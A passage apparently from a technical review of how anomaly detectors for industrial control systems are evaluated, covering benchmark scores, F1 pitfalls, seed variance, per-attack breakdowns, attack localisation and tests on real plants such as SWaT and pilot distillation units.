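| PaAno (small convolutional network) | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| KAN-AD (small neural network) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| PCA | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| CATCH (transformer) | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| TranAD | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| KNN | 0.18 | 0.19 |
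| Anomaly Transformer | 0.12 | 0.12 |

PaAno beats PCA by 0.12 in VUS-PR, which is the best evidence here that deep learning adds something. Model size doesn't explain the gain, since PaAno has about 0.3 million parameters and CATCH has 211 million.

PaAno works much like the nearest-neighbour baseline. It cuts the recording into overlapping patches of 96 time steps, and a convolutional network turns each patch into 64 numbers. The network learns to place patches that start within two steps of each other close together and very different patches far apart. A new patch's score is its average distance to the three nearest stored normal patches, and each time step gets the average score of the patches that contain it.

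In the ablation, removing both training losses lowers VUS-PR from 0.426 to 0.356. With no loss to train on, the network presumably keeps its random starting weights, but it still beats PCA. Training therefore accounts for about 0.07 of the full model's 0.12 lead over PCA, and the rest of the design accounts for about 0.05.

PaAno's rescaling may also suit plants badly. It gives every patch a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes the absolute level of each signal. This helps on the benchmark as a whole, where VUS-PR drops to 0.334 without it, but it makes a tank that holds steady at a dangerous level look much like one that holds steady at a safe level. On the benchmark's single-signal SWaT series, PaAno scores a random moment during an attack higher than a random normal moment only about 20% of the time. The rescaling is a plausible cause, though Park and Kang don't test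 it on that series.

### What TSB-AD says about SWaT and PSM

The benchmark average is a poor guide to performance on either dataset, because only two of the 180 multivariate series come from SWaT and one from PSM, while 43 are medical recordings. Park and Kang report results by dataset for PaAno but not for its competitors, so readers can't tell from their tables whether PaAno beats PCA on SWaT or PSM.

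The floor formula can reveal more about the test data. Solving it for the anomalous share gives:

a = F1 / (2 − F1)

PaAno's F1 on the single-signal SWaT series is 0.2153 in all ten runs. Because the score never varies and the detector ranks attacks below normal data, 0.2153 is almost certainly the floor, the F1 from flagging every point as anomalous. It implies that 12.1% of points are anomalous, the same share as in the original SWaT labels. *PaAno+* (2026), a follow-up to PaAno, describes TSB-AD as free of inconsistent annotations and distorted anomaly distributions, but this series probably still contains the ten-hour event.

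On PSM, PaAno's best point-wise F1 is 0.262, well below the 0.435 usually obtained by flagging every moment as anomalous. Park and Kang take the best F1 over all thresholds, which can't be lower than the F1 from flagging everything, so at most 15% of the moments they scored can be anomalous. They may have scored the training period too, since anomalies make up 11% of the whole recording. Either way, PaAno's 0.262 isn't comparable with CAAD's 0.362.

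Qiu and colleagues compared six models more directly on PSM, measuring how well each ranked anomalies by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. TimesNet reached 0.592 and NLinear, a simple linear forecaster, 0.585. The Anomaly Transformer got 0.498, although its original paper reports an F1 of almost 0.98 on PSM with point adjustment. Across their 29 multivariate datasets, deep models such as TimesNet and CATCH were among the best, but the classical methods KNN and k-means clustering were also competitive.

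### Is a gain of half a point real?

New detectors often beat the previous best F1 score by 0.005 or less. On SWaT, for a detector like GDN, a 0.005 gain amounts to detecting about six and a half more minutes of attack time. With point adjustment, detecting a single extra second can produce the same gain, if that second falls in an attack of average length that the detector would otherwise have missed.

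A different random seed alone can produce such a gain. Park and Kang trained PaAno ten times with different seeds and report a standard deviation in point-wise F1 of 0.020 on SWaT and 0.006 on PSM. Suppose two detectors both vary by a standard deviation *s*, and a researcher trains each of them *n* times. The difference between their average scores then has a standard error of s√(2/n). For a gain *d* to be at least twice that error:

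n ≥ 8 × (s / d)²

Confirming a gain of 0.005 would take 12 runs of each detector at PSM's level of variation and 128 at SWaT's. Confirming a gain of 0.05 on SWaT would take only two, although two runs are too few to estimate *s*. PCA gives the same result every time, so only the networks need repeated runs. Repeated runs account only for the randomness of training, so a different set of attacks could still reverse the detectors' ranking.

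Results can also differ between runs within one paper. Sarfraz and colleagues report an F1 of 0.787 on SWaT for their single transformer block in one table and 0.795 in another, probably from separate training runs. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.362 on PSM for CAAD in their main results but 0.338 in a test that varies one setting, and no value of that setting in the test gives 0.362.

Tuning effort matters as much as seeds. A researcher who tries 50 versions of a new model and one of PCA gives the new model 50 chances to do well. Park and Kang chose settings for every detector on the separate tuning series, using the same measure. They tried nine combinations for PaAno and four for PCA, which is close enough to be fair. Qiu and colleagues tried several settings for each method and kept the best results. If they picked those results using the test data, their scores are upper limits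 for all methods and favour those with more settings to try.

Copied scores can greatly distort a comparison. In Wang and colleagues' SWaT table, CAAD has an F1 of 0.952 and PCA 0.261, a gap of 0.69. With the PCA score of 0.833 that Sarfraz and colleagues obtained, the gap would be 0.12. Even this comparison isn't fair, because CAAD uses only 30 of the 51 signals and averages them over minutes and hours. Finding out how much CAAD adds would require running PCA on the same 30 averaged signals. Sarfraz and colleagues also copied some scores, taking the deep models' results on the spacecraft datasets MSL and SMAP from another paper.

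Every method in a results table should be scored by the same rule, including details that papers seldom mention. Qiu and colleagues list several, such as whether the test code drops the last incomplete batch of data and whether test windows overlap. On PSM, switching from overlapping to non-overlapping windows raised the area under the ROC curve for PatchTST, a transformer, from 0.578 to 0.586. This 0.008 gain is larger than the 0.007 gap between TimesNet and NLinear, a linear model, on the same data.

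Rerunning the simple baselines under identical conditions takes very little time. In the TSB-AD comparison, PCA averaged 0.1 seconds per multivariate series, and PaAno averaged 9.7 seconds.

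## Breaking the score down by attack

Detectors with nearly the same F1 on SWaT can find very different numbers of attacks. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) compares a graph-based detector with simpler ones on SWaT's process data, using the threshold that maximizes F1 for each detector.

| Detector | F1 | False-positive rate | Attacks found |
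|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.3% | 5 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.71 | 1.6% | 6 |
| Graph model, simplified | 0.74 | 0.2% | 11 |
| Graph model, complete | 0.77 | 0.4% | 15 |
| K-means clustering | 0.29 | 82.9% | 26 |
| Support vector machine | 0.24 | 86.0% | 33 |

The complete graph model detects three times as many attacks as the autoencoder, but its F1 is only 0.05 higher, because any detector that catches the ten-hour event already gets most of the available F1. The number of attacks detected isn't a good score on its own either. The support vector machine, a classical classifier, is counted as detecting 33 attacks because it flags 86% of normal time as anomalous.

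Koistinen and colleagues also tried an alarm rule that responds only to sudden rises in the anomaly score:

rise(*t*) = max(0, score(*t*) − score(*t* − 1))

With the threshold set at the 99.9th percentile of the rises in normal data, the same model found 20 attacks instead of 15, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but its F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.03. The rule flags the moments when an attack disturbs the plant but not the long stretches in between, so point-wise recall is very low. Most operators would probably still prefer this rule, although with one score every ten seconds, a false-positive rate of 0.1% comes to about nine false alarms a day.

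### One row per attack

A table with one row per attack avoids most of these problems. The tester fixes the threshold first and reports the number of false alarms next to the table. Each row gives the attack's target and length, the time from its start to the first alarm, and the component the alarm points to. An alarm that was already on when the attack began shouldn't count, or a detector that is always in alarm would appear to detect every attack with no delay. Attacks that left no trace in the data should stay in the table, since the number "detected" shows how often chance alone produces a hit.

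Few papers publish such a table. Kim and colleagues did in 2019, for a sequence-to-sequence network that reads 90 seconds of data and predicts the values at the end of a 100-second window. The next table compares some of their results with those Koistinen and colleagues obtained with the sudden-rise rule.

| Attack and target | Length | Kim and colleagues: component named | Koistinen and colleagues: first alarm after start | Component named |
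|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: valve MV-101 | 16 min | Correct | Missed | – |
| 7: level LIT-301 | 7 min | Correct | Missed | – |
| 8: pressure sensor DPIT-301 | 16 min | Correct | 14 min | Correct |
| 17: valve MV-303 | 12 min | Correct as second choice | 12 min | Correct |
| 19: analyser AIT-504 | 4 min | Missed | 5 min | Correct |
| 26: pump P-101, level LIT-301 | 24 min | One of two | 17 min | Wrong |
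| 28: pump P-302 | 9.5 h | Wrong | 37 min | Wrong |
| 29: three dosing pumps | 2 min | Missed | Missed | – |

The delays are long compared with the attacks. The alarm for attack 17 came 18 seconds before the attack ended, and the alarm for attack 19 came 19 seconds after that attack had ended. Even for the ten-hour event, the alarm came more than half an hour after the start.

The true delays may be slightly longer still. For attacks 6, 10 and 22, the first alarm is recorded 10 to 18 seconds before the attack starts. A detector can't respond to an attack that hasn't begun, so the recorded time is probably the start of the model's 60-second window. If so, every true delay is up to a minute longer than the recorded one.

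Kim and colleagues detected 29 of the 36 attacks that had a physical effect, against 25 for an earlier detector from the security company Kaspersky. Both detectors found 21 of these attacks, but they differed on 12 others, eight found only by the newer detector and four only by Kaspersky's. Kaspersky's detector almost certainly found one of those four, attack 29, by luck, because nothing changed in the data and the detector flagged a level sensor and an analyser instead of the dosing pumps.

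The 15 minutes that Kim and colleagues allow for alarms after an attack also affect the count. For a two-minute attack, this extends the time in which an alarm counts from 2 minutes to 17. If a detector raised one alarm an hour at random, its chance of hitting that attack would rise from about 3% to 25%:

1 − exp(−2/60) = 0.03

1 − exp(−17/60) = 0.25

The table would be better with separate columns for alarms during an attack and alarms after it. For attack 41, a plain "yes" doesn't show that the 2019 detector's rating was low when the attack started and high only when it ended.

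The breakdown should also list false alarms in separate rows. Kim and colleagues traced 13 separate false alarms and found that only five or six were unrelated to an attack. Most of the others occurred when the model for one stage reacted to an attack on another, and two were alarms that lasted beyond the 15-minute limit. Koistinen and colleagues similarly found that 40% of their false positives were closely related to an attack.

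A table of results by attack can also show whether two detectors are worth running together. Koistinen and colleagues detected 20 attacks using process data and 22 using network data that included message contents, and the two versions together detected 26.

### Sorting attacks by how they look in the data

*Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) argues that operators need to know what kind of disturbance they are dealing with. A valve that slams shut may call for an immediate safety shutdown, while a slowly drifting sensor may need recalibration over several hours. The paper proposes five behaviours and measures them in windows of 60 readings.

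| Behaviour | Measure | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Slope of the best-fitting line, multiplied by how well it fits (R²) | A slowly forged tank level |
| Spike | Largest change between neighbouring readings | A valve slamming shut |
| Oscillation | Share of steps at which the signal reverses direction | An unstable control loop |
| Repetition | Highest correlation with the same signal 5 to 30 readings earlier | A replayed recording |
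| Switching | Number of times an actuator changes state | A pump forced on and off |

For each behaviour, they take the 95th percentile across all signals, so one glitching sensor can't dominate the result. They then compare the five values with those from normal operation and label the window with the behaviour that stands out most, or with none if all are weak.

SWaT has 25 sensors, so the 95th percentile lies just below the second-highest value. A spike in a single sensor therefore does not change it unless other sensors respond, even though most SWaT attacks target a single point. Switching has the same problem, since one pump forced on and off by itself leaves the value at zero.

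The three plants differ clearly in these measurements. The table gives medians for normal windows, followed by medians for attack windows.

| Behaviour | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.003 → 0.001 | 0.004 → 0.005 | 0.023 → 0.059 |
| Spike | 0.216 → 0.032 | 0.116 → 0.140 | 1.732 → 2.150 |
| Oscillation | 0.363 → 0.454 | 0.119 → 0.119 | 0.644 → 0.631 |
| Repetition | 0.906 → 0.795 | 0.938 → 0.938 | 0.945 → 0.948 |

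Attacks on HAI make the readings drift and jump more, while attacks on WADI change little. On SWaT, readings jump much less during attacks than in normal operation, which Kampourakis and colleagues associate with frozen sensor values. A detector tuned on SWaT might therefore handle the abrupt changes in HAI poorly.

But about two thirds of SWaT's attack windows come from the ten-hour event, during which the attackers kept the stage 3 feed pump shut and cut off the flow to the next tank. One would expect calm readings from a partly stopped plant. The SWaT column may mostly describe this one attack, and taking medians by attack instead of by window would show whether it does.

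Kampourakis and colleagues next trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on two tasks. The first was to tell attack from normal, and the second was to name the behaviour as well. Macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, fell on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Attack or normal | Naming the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 85.44% | 37.84% |
| WADI | 85.21% | 42.92% |
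| HAI | 76.67% | 58.01% |

It would be easy to conclude that the classifier misses most kinds of attack, but the second task is harder by nature. Suppose a recording has 100 attack windows, 90 labelled "oscillation" and 10 labelled "drift". A classifier recognises every attack and every normal window but calls all the attacks "oscillation":

F1 for normal = 1

F1 for oscillation = (2 × 90) / (2 × 90 + 10) = 0.95

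F1 for drift = 0

macro-F1 = (1 + 0.95 + 0) / 3 = 0.65

The score drops from 1 to 0.65 even though no attack is missed. SWaT's labels may be about this lopsided. Kampourakis and colleagues report an entropy (a measure of how evenly the labels are spread) of 0.336 for SWaT. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, at least 89% of the attack windows have the same label, so a few rare classes can pull the average down sharply.

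The researchers also assigned the behaviour labels using their own rule of thumb, since none of the datasets records behaviours. Two of them checked 60 windows by eye and agreed with the automatic label in 98.3% of cases, but they had designed the method. The researchers state that the fall in macro-F1 does not establish hidden detection failures. To find such failures, one would keep the attack-or-normal task and report recall for each behaviour.

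### Finding out why a detector missed an attack

Once the table shows that a detector missed an attack, the next step is to find out why. In August 2026, Shi and colleagues published a three-step diagnostic workflow that examines a detector's stored residuals. They check whether the detector's model of normal operation is out of date, whether attacks stand out from normal operation at all, and whether the scoring rule and threshold use that difference well.

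For the first step, they calculate a Mahalanobis-type score for the whole test recording and take the median for each hour. They then divide the median of those hourly values by the value expected in normal operation to see whether scores have risen persistently, which requires no attack labels. If the ratio is below 3, they keep the old estimate of normal behaviour, and if it is above 10, they try updating it. On SWaT the ratio was about 8,700 for GDN and 0.18 for GeCo, so the need for an update can depend on the detector even when the recording is the same.

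To update, they recalculate the normal mean and covariance every hour from a recent 12-hour stretch and pause when alarms become frequent. They tried this on all 15 combinations of five detectors and three datasets. The check indicated an update for seven, and four of those improved. The other eight all got worse when updated anyway. GeCo's AUC on SWaT, for example, fell from 0.887 to 0.518. Average AUC was 0.751 with no updates, 0.759 with all 15 combinations updated and 0.809 with only the indicated seven updated.

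That is good evidence for checking before updating, but the check used the complete test recording, which an operator wouldn't have yet. The check also worked poorly when applied to short batches in a chemical plant, where only 5 of 17 recommended updates helped.

The second step is to measure separation for each attack. GDN's overall AUC of 0.89 on HAI is the length-weighted average of the AUCs for 50 attack intervals, which ranged from 0.25 to almost 1. The overall AUC can therefore be high even when the model misses some attacks almost entirely. Changing the threshold would help little with the worst interval, because its scores were mostly lower than those of normal operation.

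The third step keeps the residuals fixed and changes how the detector uses them. The main comparison uses average precision, the stepwise form of AUPRC. Random scores would get an average precision of about 0.02 on this test.

| GDN on HAI | Average precision |
|---|---|
| GDN-style scoring rule | 0.377 |
| Same residuals, Mahalanobis-type score | 0.573 |
| Improved network, normal reference refitted | 0.452 |
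| Improved network, original reference kept | 0.593 |

Changing only the scoring rule raised average precision by almost 0.2. The "improved network" has a small extra component that reduces its prediction error on normal data by 27.3%. Its average precision rose by 0.02 when the researchers judged its residuals with the original mean and covariance, but fell by 0.12 when they refitted those values to the new network. Better prediction of normal operation therefore doesn't guarantee better detection, and anyone who replaces a model has to repeat the first step.

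Shi and colleagues don't claim to find a single cause for each missed attack, and the cause that the workflow suggests can depend on one attack. On SWaT, for example, TranAD's AUC stayed below 0.43 with every reference they tried, which suggests weak separation. But when they excluded the ten-hour event, an update raised the AUC from 0.542 to 0.666.

### Locating the attacked component

The simplest way to locate an attack is to look for the signal with the largest prediction error. An earlier study reported that this worked for eight of ten SWaT attacks when engineers could check the top few signals. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) tested the idea on 156 manipulations of single components in SWaT, WADI and a simulated chemical plant. They ranked the signals at the moment of the first alarm.

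| Detector | Attacked component ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 39% | 68% |
| GRU | 30% | 72% |
| LSTM | 24% | 66% |

Even after checking ten signals, an engineer would miss the attacked component in more than a quarter of the detected cases.

Timing is part of the problem, because the model's window still contains mostly normal data in the first 50 seconds of an attack, and much later the whole plant has reacted and many signals look wrong. For example, attack 19 raised the reading of AIT-504 only slightly above its normal range. The error on AIT-504 was too small to set off the GRU detector, which raised its alarm more than 100 seconds later, when other parts of the plant had responded.

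Fung and colleagues also tested methods that estimate how strongly each input influences the model's error. When applied to the convolutional network at the first alarm, one of these methods, LEMNA, ranked the attacked component in the top 25% of signals on average. This improved to the top 11% when LEMNA's window started exactly with the attack. Operators don't know when the attack started, but they could try several candidate times afterwards using the historian's data.

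Small manipulations were harder to locate, and so were attacks on actuators with only a few states, such as a valve that is either open or closed. Different methods failed on different attacks, so averaging their rankings worked better than using any single method. The averaged ranking was most accurate 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, so a short wait can be worthwhile.

Newer work reports progress. Mishra and colleagues replace one sensor's readings with readings from normal moments when the rest of the plant was in a similar state, then measure how far the anomaly score falls:

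influence of sensor = score(window) − average score(window with that sensor replaced)

In the example tank, they would replace the frozen level with levels recorded while the pump was running and the inflow was similar. If the score then drops sharply, the level sensor probably caused the high score. Inserting a level from an arbitrary moment could create another impossible combination and keep the score high.

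On SWaT, this method ranked 53.7% of the attacked components in its top three, compared with 39.3% for the best earlier method. KernelSHAP, a widely used general method, scored 5.5%, about the same as picking three of 51 signals at random.

Attack 28, the ten-hour event, dominates these averages over windows because it takes up about 63% of SWaT's anomalous time. Its only target is pump P-302. If the windows are evenly spaced, a method that always output "P-302" would score at least 63%, higher than all the others, so only results by attack could confirm the gain.

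Koistinen and colleagues report location results for each attack, and found a correct component for 15 of the 20 attacks they detected. Their rule is generous, because each alarm lists three signals and an attack counts as located if any alarm includes a correct one. For attack 28, the eleven alarms listed eight different signals, but none was P-302. Most of the eight were flow, pressure and chemical sensors further along the process, which could still have led an engineer towards the blocked flow.

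How accurate the list has to be depends on its users. Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate hypothetical lists from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of ten signals that omitted the attacked one in 5% of cases received an average rating of 4.3. At an omission rate of 40%, roughly what the LSTM's raw errors produced on SWaT, the average fell to 1.6, below the 2.4 for showing all 34 signals in the survey's example.

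## Testing beyond the benchmark: evidence from real plants

Two studies from 2026 tested detectors on physical plants outside the usual benchmarks. Both found that detection was much weaker there than on a simulated plant, but they disagree about whether deep models are worth using.

### Thirty methods on a distillation plant

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 deep and four classical methods on data from a pilot distillation plant in Straubing, Germany. The plant has 34 sensors and actuators, and the recordings have one row every 30 seconds. One dataset covers water, another a mixture of butanol and water, and the third a group of ethers abbreviated as OME. The anomalies are faults, such as clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operators' mistakes. Staff caused some of them on purpose because they hadn't occurred naturally.

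The recordings belong to a collection that Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) introduced in *NoBOOM*. The collection also includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF, which doesn't allow every detail of that process to be published.

Researchers usually test such methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. The 30 methods averaged an F1 of 0.859 on this simulator and 0.532 on the pilot plant. The last column of the table gives the point-wise F1 of a detector that flags every point, calculated from the share of each test recording that is anomalous.

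| Dataset | Average of 30 methods | Best deep | Best classical | Alarm always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butanol | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.588 | 0.58 |
| OME | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.666 | 0.53 |
| Water | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.433 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.532 | 0.624 | 0.562 | 0.50 |

The average method barely beats the permanent alarm, and on butanol it does worse. The comparison is rough because Hartung and colleagues use a range-based F1, which penalises an alarm that covers several events, so the permanent alarm may score lower on their metric. But the average AUPRC on the pilot plant is also only slightly above chance. It is 0.361, while random scores would get about 0.34 because 34% of the test data are anomalous on average.

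The simulator also makes detection look easier than it is. Its faults are sudden steps that last for the whole test run, and Hartung and colleagues cite an earlier result in which an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 on the simulated data. Part of the drop from 0.859 to 0.532 is therefore due to the simulated faults being easy to detect.

Hartung and colleagues give three reasons for the rest. Real faults develop gradually, over 10 to 60 minutes in this plant, and at first stay within normal variation. The plant's sensors are 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulated ones. The control loops also respond to faults and partly hide them.

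A controller can hide a fault. Suppose the example tank now has a controller that holds the level at 650 mm by adjusting the inflow, and the tank starts to leak 0.1 cubic metres an hour. The controller raises the inflow from 2.4 to 2.5 cubic metres an hour, and the level stays at 650 mm. A detector that monitors only the level cannot detect the leak. The inflow changes by only 4%, and the noise on its sensor may be 1% or 2%. A detector therefore needs the controllers' outputs as well as the quantities they control.

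These reasons are plausible, but the study doesn't test them separately. A researcher could add realistic noise to the simulator, then replace its sudden faults with gradual ones, and measure how far F1 falls after each change.

A second German group had similar results with a different distillation plant. Its 2025 paper, *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, reports that methods with excellent results on Tennessee Eastman data performed very poorly in preliminary tests on the real plant.

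### Eleven detectors at a fixed false-positive rate

Blakely tested whether the gap also appears with attack-like disturbances and a strict limit on false alarms. The real plant was a liquid-sodium test loop with 143 channels, and the simulated one was again Tennessee Eastman, with 53. Blakely inserted disturbances into recordings of normal operation and measured the share of disturbed samples that each detector flagged at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

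The nine disturbances include a slow sensor drift, small set-point changes that look like an operator's, and a replay of earlier readings. Each has four severity levels, scaled to the normal range of the channel it changes. The main results use the second level, at which values spread well beyond their usual positions but stay within the permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would not go off.

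On the sodium loop, classical methods flagged every disturbed sample for seven of the nine disturbances, while neural methods never flagged more than 12%. The next table averages results over the seven disturbances that can run on both plants, using the best detector in each family for each disturbance.

| Family | Simulator | Sodium loop |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (PCA and three others) | 0.86 | 0.72 |
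| Causal (models of which signals influence which) | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Dependency (models of correlations between signals) | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Neural (autoencoder and LSTM) | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Nearly all of the classical family's loss comes from one disturbance, an artificial oscillation in flow, on which its best rate fell from 1.00 to 0.06. No family detected the replay on either plant. Replayed readings were normal when the historian first stored them, so a detector that looks for unusual values has little to detect.

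A rate of 0.12 means that the detector flagged 12% of the samples taken during disturbances, so it may have detected more than 12% of the disturbances themselves. In an hour-long disturbance sampled every 30 seconds, that would be about 14 flagged samples, which could be enough to alert an operator. Blakely doesn't report how many disturbances each detector flagged at least once.

The results also show why it's risky to rely on a single detector. Change-point detection, one of the classical methods, scores how fast the readings change. If an attacker adds a constant *c* to every reading, the differences between readings stay the same:

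(x(*t*) + c) − (x(*t* − 1) + c) = x(*t*) − x(*t* − 1)

In the sodium loop, the method ranked attacked samples no better than chance on this disturbance. It did worse than chance when an attacker froze a sensor, because a frozen reading changes even less than a normal one. PCA separated the frozen readings from normal ones perfectly, and the best classical detector flagged every sample with the constant offset. But change-point detection ranked the samples perfectly on four other disturbances.

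Blakely's results may not apply widely, for several reasons. The test periods lie inside the training period, so the study doesn't measure how detectors cope with later data. Only two of the detectors are neural, and Blakely did not tune their settings. The autoencoder compresses 143 channels into four numbers, which may be too few to describe even normal operation. Blakely warns that 96.4% of the plant's labelled segments were steady, with no start-ups or shutdowns, and expects neural models to do better in a plant that changes state often. The two plants also run different processes, so the gap between them can't be attributed to simulation alone.

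### Why the studies disagree about deep models

Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep methods keep an advantage under real conditions, but Blakely's networks did worst on the real plant. The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect this comparison.

| | Hartung and colleagues | Blakely |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | Faults, with control loops responding | Disturbances written into recordings |
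| Measure | Range-based F1 and AUPRC | Samples flagged at 0.1% false positives |
| Detectors | 26 deep, 4 classical | 2 neural, 4 classical, 5 others |
| Tuning | Settings chosen for each dataset, up to 24 hours per method | One setup for both plants, no tuning of the networks |
| Training data | 4% to 24% anomalous | Undisturbed |

Of the 30 detectors in the first study, 26 are deep, which favours deep methods when the best of each kind are compared. If all 30 were equally good and ranked at random, a deep one would come first on a given dataset 87% of the time, and on all three about 65% of the time. The "best deep" average of 0.624 also combines two methods, an LSTM-based one that was best on butanol and water and a type of variational autoencoder that was best on OME. The best single deep method, which an engineer could actually install, appears to average 0.590. No single classical method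 can average more than 0.562, so the deep method still leads by at least 0.028.

The study's texts differ in emphasis. The abstract of Hartung and colleagues' *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), posted four months before the conference paper, reports that PCA and other simple techniques often match or beat more complex models. Both descriptions can be true, because on all three datasets the best classical method scored above the average of all 30 methods but below the best deep one.

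The measures differ even more than the detectors. Suppose a method on the OME data has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.7, for an F1 of 0.65. Since 36% of the test data are anomalous, its false-positive rate is:

(0.36 × 0.7 × 0.4 / 0.6) / 0.64 = 26%

That is about 260 times Blakely's limit. A method could easily outperform others at such a loose setting and fail at a strict one, because results at the loose setting depend on how it ranks ordinary readings, while results at the strict setting depend only on its few highest scores.

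The type of anomaly may matter too. Blakely added the disturbances to the data after it was recorded, so no controller reacted to them. A forged reading immediately breaks its usual correlation with the other signals, which is what PCA detects. A gradual fault that a controller partly masks may show up only in how signals relate over time, where a neural network could have an advantage over PCA.

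Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same deep and classical detectors an equal number of tuning trials on a single plant, testing them on both real faults and artificially inserted disturbances, and reporting both measures for each test. If the networks did better on the faults but worse on the disturbances at the same false-positive rate, the type of anomaly would explain the difference. If the ranking changed only with the measure, the choice of measure would explain it. If tuning alone closed the gap, Blakely's result would be weak evidence about networks in general.

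The pilot-plant data are public, so part of this could start now. The water recordings cover about 520 hours (62,400 rows), which is long enough for a rough test with a 0.1% limit on false positives. The OME recordings are too short, because 30 hours gives only 3,600 rows and the limit would allow at most three false positives.

Until someone runs that experiment, neither study is a good reason to rule out a family of detectors at a new site. PCA takes so little compute that it makes sense to include it in any trial and to keep a neural network only if it outperforms PCA on that plant.

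### Does a result on SWaT carry over?

Neither study used SWaT or PSM, so neither shows how well a score on those datasets predicts performance elsewhere. A model trained on SWaT can't run unchanged at another plant, because its inputs are SWaT's own 51 signals. At most, the choice of method could carry over.

Blakely compares how the detectors ranked on the two plants, which gives some indirect evidence on that choice. At the 0.1% limit, about 22% of detector pairs changed order from one plant to the other. Across all four severities, the rankings agreed more than chance would predict, but at the second severity alone the agreement was not clearly better than chance. The rankings also agreed less between two disturbances on the same plant than between the two plants. A benchmark with the wrong attacks may therefore mislead an engineer more than one from the wrong plant.

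The closest test of a SWaT model in later use comes from Koistinen and colleagues, who trained their graph model on the 2015 recording and ran it on recordings from 2017 and 2019. They had set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On normal data from 2017, the rate rose to around 1%, or three to four false alarms an hour. The same few sensors repeatedly triggered these alarms, especially the conductivity sensor AIT-201, whose readings had already shifted within the 2015 data.

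Koistinen and colleagues tried recalculating the threshold from the 2017 data and, separately, training a new model on that data. Both changes brought the false-alarm rate on the 2019 recordings back to normal, but the detector no longer caught attacks well. They suspect that the testbed had changed between the recordings, altering the relationships between signals. The 2019 recordings contain only five or six attacks each, too few for a precise detection rate, but the result is still good reason not to treat a normal false-alarm rate after retraining as proof that detection still works.

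Rules based on engineering knowledge might transfer better to new plants. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Detect First, Explain Later*, wrote rules such as "an open valve should mean more flow" and raised alarms based on how violations built up over time. Without retraining, the detector raised 4 false alarms on HAI and 21 on BATADAL, a water-distribution dataset, compared with 328 and 127 for Isolation Forest. An engineer must still match the rules to each plant's valves and sensors, and false alarms rose about fivefold from HAI to BATADAL.

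There seems to be no comparable test for PSM. Its anonymised server measurements have no counterparts in a plant, so it's hard to see how anyone could test a PSM-trained model there.

### What five years did to a detector's assumptions

The iTrust team in Singapore has run detectors on a live plant instead of a recording. Raman and colleagues present their lessons as guidance for city-scale plants, but they describe experiments done mostly on SWaT. SWaT produces about 7,200 gallons of water a day, while their example of a large plant produces 100 million gallons, roughly 14,000 times as much. The lessons therefore describe problems that a large plant should expect, but that the team did not observe in one.

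Two of the problems appeared during a security exercise in 2020, when the team ran a detector trained on the 2015 data. In 2015 the level in the stage 4 tank had stayed between 800 and 1,000 mm. During the exercise the operators let it vary between 250 and 1,000 mm, and the detector raised alarms about acceptable behaviour. Valve MV-101 had also worn. It took 7 to 9 seconds to open or close in 2015 but 12 to 15 seconds by 2020, and the detector raised alarms about the delay.

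Raman and colleagues count both as false alarms and recommend that detectors update themselves and report worn components. But the two cases need different responses. The model should learn the new tank range, which is now normal. A valve that has become more than 50% slower may need maintenance, so an engineer should look at it before anyone retrains the model to accept the delay.

Engineers can monitor a large plant with one large model or several small ones. On SWaT, the team compared six autoencoders, one for each stage, with three that each covered neighbouring stages and one that covered the whole plant. The six single-stage models did best. Later detectors, which used the plant's engineering drawings to group signals, did better still. Such drawings may be even more useful in a large plant, where far more signals could be correlated by chance.

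Glitches in the data also caused false alarms. The team filtered out invalid messages before they reached the detector and required a discrepancy to last for a set time before the detector raised an alarm. This waiting period also delays every true alarm.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) is another way to ignore brief glitches. It adds up the part of each residual that exceeds an allowance *k*:

S(*t*) = max(0, S(*t* − 1) + |residual(*t*)| − k)

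If CUSUM has an allowance of 1 and raises an alarm above 9, a steady residual of 3 triggers the alarm in the fifth second, while a single residual of 6 never does. CUSUM combined with forecasting models had the shortest delays of the methods the team tried on the live plant, and it could detect attacks within 9 seconds of launch. Koistinen and colleagues' graph model took minutes to detect many of SWaT's recorded attacks, but the attacks and models were too different for a direct comparison.

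### Adapting a detector after installation

A detector can also adjust itself as new data arrive, without waiting for a full retraining. *CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) starts from an autoencoder and looks for alarms that are probably false. It collects normal windows that got high anomaly scores during validation. When a new window raises an alarm, CANDI checks whether the autoencoder's internal summary of it resembles any of these. If it does, CANDI treats the alarm as false and learns from the window, along with some windows that raised no alarm. The original autoencoder stays fixed, and only small layers added before and after it change.

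The table shows F1 on SWaT for three versions of the detector. Each threshold should flag the given share of normal validation data. M2N2 is an earlier method that updates the whole network using windows below the threshold.

| Share flagged in validation | No adaptation | M2N2 | CANDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.291 | 0.711 | 0.752 |
| 1% | 0.287 | 0.700 | 0.738 |
| 5% | 0.291 | 0.636 | 0.624 |

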